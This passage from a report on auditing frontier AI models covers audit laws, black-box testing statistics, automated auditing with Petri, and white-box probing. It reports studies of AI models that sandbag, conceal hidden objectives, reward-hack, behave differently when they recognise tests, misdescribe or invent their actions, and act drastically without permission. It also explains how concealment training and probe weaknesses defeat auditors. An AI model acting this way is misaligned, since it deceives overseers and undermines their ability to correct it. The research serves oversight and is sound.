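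The comparison also holds only if AI auditors have something like accounting rules to apply. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, says AI auditors lack comprehensive standards, a framework for professional conduct and enough resources. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for similar reasons and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of doubtful quality.

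This objection is stronger against some audits than others. Most of what Illinois requires is checking whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, which can be done without an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The external evaluators under the EU code have to do something close to judging whether the tests were good enough, which is much harder. Illinois avoids much of the problem, but its audits are less informative as a result.

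An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have set up a commission to publish standards, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final act has no commission. Instead, working groups will help identify standards, and each organisation that applies for approval will propose its own tests and methods. The state's criteria are due the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have little to borrow from California.

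The shortage of auditors is a problem in the short term because few people understand frontier models and don't work for a frontier company. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web, but that is a small number to oversee a whole continent. Six companies now have to hire auditors within the same few weeks. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argues that a new market will attract people to fill it. That seems right over several years, and Illinois allowed about 18 months, but the argument is less reassuring for companies facing a December deadline.

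Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the companies that Illinois covers. Even a $5 million audit would take only 1% of the smallest one's annual revenue. The public cost is also modest. California's agency expects to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on AB 1405, and registration fees may cover some of that. Cost matters more to independent groups that want to audit without the company's money. METR's investigation shows that investigating a single incident can cost more than a university could pay.

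The most serious worry is that an audit may protect the company more than the public. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill in which certification by a private body would have given a developer civil immunity for harm that its AI caused. Developers would have had good reason to look for the least demanding certifier. Under the final act, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not conclusive evidence. That is a large improvement, though a company's lawyers can still show a jury a favourable report.

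Audits could also help companies avoid stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require third-party audits nationally but override state laws that impose new duties on developers in the same areas. It had not advanced by September. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports building a de facto national standard out of similar state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism". A company can sincerely support audits and still prefer a single set of rules that it helped shape. Whether the public benefits depends on how demanding the national audit is compared with the state laws it replaces.

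A mandate can also fail when outsiders can't tell whom it covers. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and only 18 had posted an audit. The law let employers judge whether their tools were covered, so the investigators couldn't tell which of the others were breaking it. Illinois's law has a similar weakness, because only the developer knows exactly how much compute a model used, so outsiders have to estimate whether it passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

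## Studying a model through its answers alone

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to read a frontier developer's internal records. Most academics will still have only black-box access through an ordinary account. Careful tests with that access can check many claims about how a model behaves, but they reveal much less about why.

### From a claim to a measured rate

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. To check this, an outside auditor must first turn it into a claim that a test could contradict, such as "when a user says something false, Sonnet 5 agrees less often than Sonnet 4.6". The auditor should write down the claim and a rule for what counts as agreeing before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to pick whichever rule gives the most interesting answer.

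The rule for what counts as a failure can change a model's failure rate considerably. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates each model's rate in three ways. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds other answers where the model should have refused, and the broadest also includes gibberish.

The auditor then chooses prompts that resemble the conversations the claim is about. The user should be right in some of them, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score.

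The auditor should next record the exact version of the model and its settings, including the system prompt, whether the model reasons before answering, and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The auditor should also record the date, because the service can change even when the model's name doesn't. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

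A model can answer the same prompt well nine times and badly the tenth, so the auditor has to ask it more than once. The stress-testing paper used 90 prompts and collected 9,000 answers from each model, or about 100 per prompt. Another model usually grades the answers because there are so many to read.

The auditor must then check the grader by labelling a sample of answers by hand. For example, one grader in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) looks for coding agents that edit files when the user has only asked a question. A person checked ten of its decisions, including clear and borderline cases, and agreed with seven. The person had ignored trivial edits, which the written rule counted, so the paper treats the grader as correct. That seems fair, but seven out of ten is weak evidence either way. If the ten had been a random sample, the true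 rate of agreement could have been anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

With a larger hand-labelled sample, the auditor can correct for the grader's mistakes:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the grader flags 8% of answers as sycophantic. If it catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 3% of the others, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 5.7%.

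Finally, the auditor reports how far chance could have moved the result. For a rate p based on n independent answers, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If an auditor finds flattery in 5% of 1,000 independent answers, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points. But if the 1,000 answers are ten replies to each of 100 prompts, they are not independent, because some prompts elicit flattery more often than others. With m replies per prompt and a correlation of ρ between replies to the same prompt, n answers are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to 182, and the margin grows to 3.2 points. An auditor with money for more queries should therefore usually spend it on new prompts rather than on more replies to the same ones.

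### Paired prompts, simulated users and donated conversations

The method used in résumé experiments on hiring discrimination also works on language models. An auditor writes two versions of a prompt that differ in one respect, such as whether the user claims to be a doctor, and compares the answers.

Pairing also reduces noise. Suppose a model agrees with 100 of 1,000 false claims when the user is a doctor and 80 of 1,000 when the user is not. If the auditor used different claims for each group, the difference would be 2 points with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the auditor used the same 1,000 claims for both, the model might have agreed with both versions of 70 claims, only the doctor's version of 30, and only the other version of 10. Only the 40 claims with differing answers affect the difference, and the margin of error falls to 1.2 points.

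Anthropic used a similar design in 2025 to study whistleblowing. Its researchers placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine tasks, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. They then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models tried to report the wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets, which suggests they were partly following a familiar story.

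The pairs in this study were not exact, however, because Anthropic used Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents the rest of the scenario. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the model invents different details on every run, so other details change along with the feature under study.

Some problems appear only over a long conversation, and simulated users help to find them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) created 30 user profiles by combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six reasons for talking to a chatbot, such as seeking approval for a risky decision. A language model played each user in repeated conversations with nine chatbots, and automated graders scored individual turns and whole conversations. The researchers avoided openly forbidden requests so that any harm would come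 from the chatbot's behaviour. They caution that the simulated users only approximate real patients. A model playing someone in a manic episode may be more coherent, or more stereotyped, than a real person.

Conversations donated by real users avoid this problem. People who use coding agents such as Claude Code can publish their session histories with a tool called DataClaw. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compares tests with 333 records of real use, assembled from these histories and shared chat logs. Some of the coding sessions show agents taking unauthorised actions or deleting data.

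Donated records can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for, but they are a poor measure of how common a failure is. Someone whose agent deleted a week's work has more reason to publish the session than someone whose agent did what they asked. Li and colleagues also warn that their public collection probably doesn't match any company's real traffic. Only the company can randomly sample all of its conversations.

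### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%.

That may sound reassuring, but a popular model has a great many conversations.

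| True failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Expected failures in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 10 |

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of never appearing in a test of 3,000 trials, yet it would occur about 1,000 times in ten million conversations. Failures this rare can matter. The safety workarounds that Anthropic caught through monitoring in Mythos 5.1 were even rarer, and an outsider with a typical research budget could easily have missed them all.

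Large tests can also separate models that look equally good in small ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates failure rates on simple arithmetic problems using up to a million trials. On one type of problem, an open-weight model from OpenAI failed 0.0254% of the time and one from Alibaba 0.0614%. At those rates, 3,000 trials would produce about one failure for the first model and two for the second, too few to reliably tell the models apart.

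A grader's false alarms matter more as failures get rarer. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, 30,000 answers contain about three real failures. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers adds about 300 false alarms. An auditor who reported the grader's raw count would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold, though a person can read the flagged answers in a few days.

Testers can sometimes get by with fewer trials. If a failure requires two steps, each with a 1% chance, they can estimate each probability separately from a few hundred trials and multiply the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this method to 1951. It works only if testers start the second set of trials from situations the model would reach after the first step.

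*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts to a much larger number of queries. Like all the calculations above, its forecast applies only to prompts like those the auditor sampled. If real users ask different things, the true rate could be much higher, even after a million clean trials.

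### Automated auditing

Writing scenarios by hand and reading the results takes a lot of time. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to let AI models do most of this work. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing what to investigate. An auditor model then plans a scenario, plays the user, and invents the results of any tools the target model tries to use. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception and sycophancy.

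In the first published results, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, at about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the worst, at more than 0.4. Anthropic's own model came first on a test Anthropic had built, but the company released the tool so that others could repeat the comparison. It also warned that Sonnet 4.5's result was harder to interpret because the model often speculated about whether it was being tested.

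Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Two auditor models ran each one and three judges scored every transcript, which produced 1,086 scores per target model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It often took an action nobody had requested and then misdescribed it when the user asked. Anthropic advised readers to use the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios invite each kind of misbehaviour.

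The latest major version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic also handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as neutral. An add-on called Dish runs the target model inside the software real users have. Meridian Labs says this gives the target its real system prompt and tools, so the auditor has to invent less.

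An audit with Petri still depends heavily on the information available to the auditor model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditors different background material and measured "reward hacking", here meaning cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They paired each of two auditors with each of two targets and ran about 20 audits per condition. Judges scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

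When auditors received an open-source codebase for inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two were already near the minimum. When auditors instead received records of the target's behaviour on a related test, scores rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The records themselves may not have mattered much, because giving auditors only a summary of the test produced most of the increase. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

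A Petri score depends on both the auditor and the target. A target may look honest only because the auditor set no good trap. Comparisons between models are more reliable if the same auditor tests every model with the same material, but one model may still be more vulnerable to the tricks that auditor uses most.

The judges make mistakes too. In the same study, the three judges agreed only moderately on behaviour (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one audit, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so the judge had no real audit to assess. It gave the target the lowest score, which made a technical failure look like good behaviour in the results.

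Judges seem to do better with a narrower task. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 transcripts by hand and compared several judges against those labels. A judge that scored one trait at a time matched the hand labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every trait at once.

Automated auditing is probably most useful for finding problems. A transcript in which a model deceives a user is worth reading even if nobody knows how common such transcripts are, but the average scores deserve much less confidence.

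### Detecting a changed or substituted model

An auditor who tests a model for a month needs to know that it was the same model throughout. Many companies sell access to other developers' open-weight models, and a seller can save money by using a smaller model or a compressed version of the weights without telling customers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison between two collections of text. The auditor generates answers from the published weights, collects answers to the same prompts from the seller, and measures how similar every two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. The distance between the two collections is then

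distance = average similarity within the first + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

If both collections come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the collections many times and recalculate the distance each time.

The test typically caught compressed or otherwise altered models 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, the researchers used it to check 31 services selling four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

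*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that honest sellers' software could also make the answers differ, so a difference does not prove cheating. The paper also found that the test often missed compressed versions of smaller models.

Newer methods cost less to run. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it keeps switching between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can make it settle on one.

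The researchers found such prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that produced different answers. Later they sent a few of these again. An unchanged model that is equally likely to choose either of two words will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the researchers averaged over five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

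Researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One seller confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per service per year, which almost any university could afford.

One-word answers can also identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number, colour or animal in four languages. The answers were far from random. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to answer 47, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Bruckner could check a model's identity with an error rate of 7.3% by using all 40 combinations of question and language. The study cost about $34.

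Bruckner then compared sellers offering the same model. In 10 of 34 pairs, the answers differed more than expected for a single model. An official update or permitted compression could also cause such differences, so Bruckner doesn't accuse anyone of fraud.

A careful cheat might substitute a cheaper model for only one request in ten. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to catch this while allowing for honest differences between sellers. The auditor runs the claimed model's weights and calculates how surprising each answer is:

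z = (total surprise of the answer − expected total surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. An honest seller's settings tend to shift the z-scores of all answers together, so the auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the z-scores centre on zero. Answers from another model still stand out after this adjustment, so the auditor counts the answers with z-scores above 3 and compares that count with the number that honest settings produce.

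With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. It caught one-in-ten substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, caught none in the cases where TokenRhythm compared the methods. API-TAIL also caught none when the substitute was the previous release from the developer's own platform and the service used ordinary settings.

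These methods are less useful for frontier models. API-TAIL needs the weights, which rules out Claude and GPT. Bruckner's method needs a version of the model that the auditor already trusts, and Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs only earlier answers from the same service, but they tested it mainly on cheap models. An academic could still use it to look for changes in Claude during a study, though it would not show whether Anthropic had changed the weights or just the system prompt.

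### What answers reveal about training data

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. If a model can continue an obscure document exactly for several paragraphs, the text was almost certainly in its data, though the copy may have come from another website. A failure to continue it is very weak evidence that the text was absent, because models don't memorise most of their training data, and companies may train them not to repeat the parts they do.

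A subtler method is to compare how well a model predicts a document with how well it predicts similar ones it can't have seen, such as pages written after its training ended. If it predicts the older document better, it may have been trained on it. This method works best with grey-box access. The comparison also has to be fair, since newer pages may be harder to predict just because they cover less familiar subjects.

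Answers also contain clues to a model's ancestry. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family gave more similar answers than models of the same size. Bruckner correctly guessed a model's family from its one-word answers 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. One product that a company sold as its own was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. Later training can hide this evidence, as it did for a model that Nvidia built from Llama but whose answers looked more like Qwen's.

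Outsiders can therefore sometimes show that a text or another model contributed to training. But they usually can't find out how much code the data contained, what the company filtered out or which answers it rewarded. An academic would need to know about these choices to influence the next model.

### Sensitive prompts, contaminated tests and weak elicitation

Prompt sensitivity affects all the designs above. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, even a short profile of the user made models agree more readily. Auditors can reduce the problem by writing several versions of each prompt and reporting how much the results vary, which a single average would hide.

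Tests also become less informative once they are public, because their questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data. The model may then do well from memory. Companies disclose too little about their data for outsiders to rule this out. Writing new questions helps for a while, and keeping them secret helps for longer. But other researchers can't check secret questions, and the company that runs the model still receives them all when the model is tested.

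Elicitation is weak when the tester fails to bring out something the model can do. A model may fail at a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because it lacked the right tools, had too little time or ran into a safeguard. A test can therefore confirm that a model has an ability, but can't rule one out. Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they asked models to tell tests from real use. A set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1 worked well on some models but made others look less capable than they were.

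In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope and say that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. That description is a little unfair, since a good audit measures what a model does instead of asking the model to assess itself. Their point that a model's behaviour varies with its context is harder to answer, because no tester can try every context.

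### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which can change how it behaves. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 20% of the time at one point in training and 80% later. Counting mentions probably underestimates awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

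Asking the model directly gives something closer to an upper limit. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests and the rest from real use. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a real-world workflow, and combined the answers into a score. They calculated the chance that a random test would get a higher score than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones, so current models may well do better still.

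Some of this apparent skill may come from recognising a style. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores.

Ahlqvist and colleagues made the choice more direct by giving each target two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the target would choose the audit half the time.

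The researchers then tried to make the audits more realistic. At each turn, the auditor wrote four possible messages and revised each one twice, using advice from a copy of the target. The copy also chose which version to send.

| Target | Ordinary audit chosen as more realistic | Revised audit chosen as more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
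| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Real coding software, of the kind Dish provides, had a similar effect on Sonnet 4.6 in coding scenarios, raising its figure from 9% to 21%. Opus 4.8's figure rose only from 2% to 3%. These models could therefore easily identify even the better audits when asked to.

The revised audits also found different problems from the ordinary ones. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator without permission. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often flattered users or reported actions it had not taken. These differences suggest that the ordinary audits misrepresented what users might encounter. They don't show that the models had been hiding anything, because the revised scenarios were longer and less blunt.

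Making a test more realistic can also make it miss misbehavior. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more natural for version 2.0, the combined changes reduced Claude models' talk of being in a test by a median of 47%. But some models then took less initiative, apparently because they never noticed the opportunities to misbehave that the auditor had buried among ordinary documents.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly. Another study, on open-weight models, found small effects at most. The direction of the effect can also vary, since a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation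 is real.

An auditor who can see only the answers cannot reliably tell whether a model behaves well in general or only because it has recognised the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. That was probably the right decision, since a good result would have been almost impossible to interpret. A model that recognised the test without saying so would have been harder to catch, because finding unspoken awareness usually requires examining the model's internal activity.

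## What deeper technical access adds

In 2026, Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it mentioned being in a test in 41–51% of samples, so Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

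### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can't try every input, so they can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave badly.

Black-box testers can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because its explanation often differs from how it reached the answer.

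Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about what a trained network will do, but the weights reveal more.

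With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and a program can use this to adjust the input step by step towards one that makes the model fail. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models, and then found that the attacks also worked on these closed ones.

Casper and colleagues mainly surveyed what auditors can do with each kind of access. They did not test whether auditors with more access reach better verdicts, but later experiments have.

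### Reading output probabilities

An auditor with grey-box access can measure how likely a model is to give an answer that it has never actually given. The auditor supplies a prompt and the worrying answer, reads the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of that answer, and multiplies them:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the worrying answer is the single word "yes", and its probability is 1 in 10,000. A black-box auditor would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a grey-box auditor can read its probability from one query.

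A model can give the same harmful advice in countless ways, each very unlikely, and nobody can add up all their probabilities, so the most common mistake is to treat the probability of one wording as the probability of the behaviour. The method therefore works best on questions with short, fixed answers. It's also harder to use on a model that reasons before it answers, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning, which varies from run to run.

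### Examining internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build one for evaluation awareness, an auditor collects some prompts that are clearly tests and others that are clearly real use. The auditor runs the model on both sets, records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h, and chooses w and b to make this score high for tests and low for real use:

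score = w · h + b

On a new prompt, a high score suggests that the model has recognised a test, even if it doesn't mention one.

Casper and colleagues give an example of how deeper access could help auditors test for sycophancy. If no classifier can tell from a model's internal activity whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views, the model is very unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This would be stronger evidence than a set of balanced answers, though a badly made classifier would also fail to tell the difference.

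A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information either. To check this, the auditor can steer the model by adding a chosen direction, v, to its internal activity:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction probably matters to it.

Anthropic has used both techniques on its own models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time but said it was being tested only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity related to this awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

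An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI required another kind of access, the ability to edit o3's written reasoning. Removing the model's thoughts about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

These results are good evidence that black-box tests can make a model look safer than it is. But outsiders can't reproduce the results on closed models without the company's help. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as a company's own testers. This seems reasonable, though Apollo also earns its income from such evaluations.

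A probe can fail by responding to something that merely accompanies the behaviour of interest. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) deliberately exploited this weakness in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

### Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. To look for it, an auditor can train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and test it again. A sharp rise in the score suggests that the ability was already there, because a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill. But they can teach something simpler, such as the answer format, so the score may also rise for a model that wasn't sandbagging.

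Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested this in a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm that they had the ability. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

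The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Questioning failed partly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes did better, correctly identifying one sandbagger on many tests, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms.

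The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But training sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning is therefore better at measuring an ability than at proving that a model hid it. That is enough for many safety decisions, since a company mainly needs to know what its model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. But the demonstration has to come from the same test, because examples from other tests did not work. This could be a problem for dangerous tasks, because an auditor may not have a correct answer or may not want to write one down.

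### The hidden-objectives experiment

Auditing is harder when auditors don't know what kind of flaw to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a search by giving a model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, even when people would dislike the result.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases in conversation. The model also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific behaviors. Finally, they trained it to conceal that aim.

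Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included questioning the model, searching the data and using sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal activity into features that a person can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts through an API and did not find the objective.

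The fourth team probably failed because the model's answers showed its odd habits but not what connected them. Someone who sees the model add chocolate to an unlikely recipe can note the quirk, but would have to guess that it is related to reward models. The other teams could find documents that explained the connection.

The result supports Casper and colleagues, but less strongly than it may seem. Only one team worked through the API, so its failure could reflect its choices as well as its access. The other three had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The data may explain much of their success, and a company's real data is unlikely to include such helpful descriptions of the flaw. Unlike the game by Taylor and colleagues, this one had no harmless models, so it didn't test whether the teams would raise false alarms.

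### AuditBench and the value of good questions

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The combinations produced 56 models.

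The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
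| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

An auditor can have the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format (text completion), write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue an answer whose first words the auditor supplies (prefilling). All three can get around training that taught the model to keep quiet when speaking as an assistant. They helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the investigator used the tools without that help, it did no better than with ordinary chat, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

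White-box tools did worse than these. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

The investigator often didn't use what the tools found. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding. Steering models towards honesty made some of them claim misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

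Sparse autoencoders did help with some behaviours. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator's success rate rose from 1 in 16 with chat alone to 8 in 16 with the autoencoder, but it was 15 in 16 with prefilling and a helper.

Good questioning therefore beat white-box tools in this experiment, but that isn't a strong argument for denying auditors the weights. The three best tools require control over the exact text that a model receives. Anyone with the weights has that control, but commercial chat services often don't allow it. A more capable investigator might also make better use of internal evidence. The results do undermine the assumption that an auditor with more access will find more. On the hardest models, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

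### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

These experiments need planted flaws because scoring an audit requires knowing the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal activity in ways that are fairly easy to read. A flaw that develops over a whole training run may be more spread out and even harder to find with white-box tools.

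Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models specifically to fool auditors, while a flaw that arises by accident may be less well hidden. If a model sandbags without being trained to, its written reasoning might reveal it, but the kind of fine-tuning that easily unlocked the models with passwords might not work on it.

AuditBench's success rates are more useful for comparing tools, and they don't measure the chance of catching a real flaw. Even the comparison between tools changes with how the researchers planted the behaviour.

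### Comparing checkpoints

To study a flaw that nobody planted, auditors can run the same test on successive checkpoints from a real training run, as Yao and colleagues did with open models. The results show when a behaviour appears or grows, but auditors can still misread the cause because many things change between two checkpoints. For example, a later checkpoint may behave differently just because it understands the test better.

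In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to avoid this mistake. They studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 to find out whether training had made the model more inclined to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, than to do what users or OpenAI wanted.

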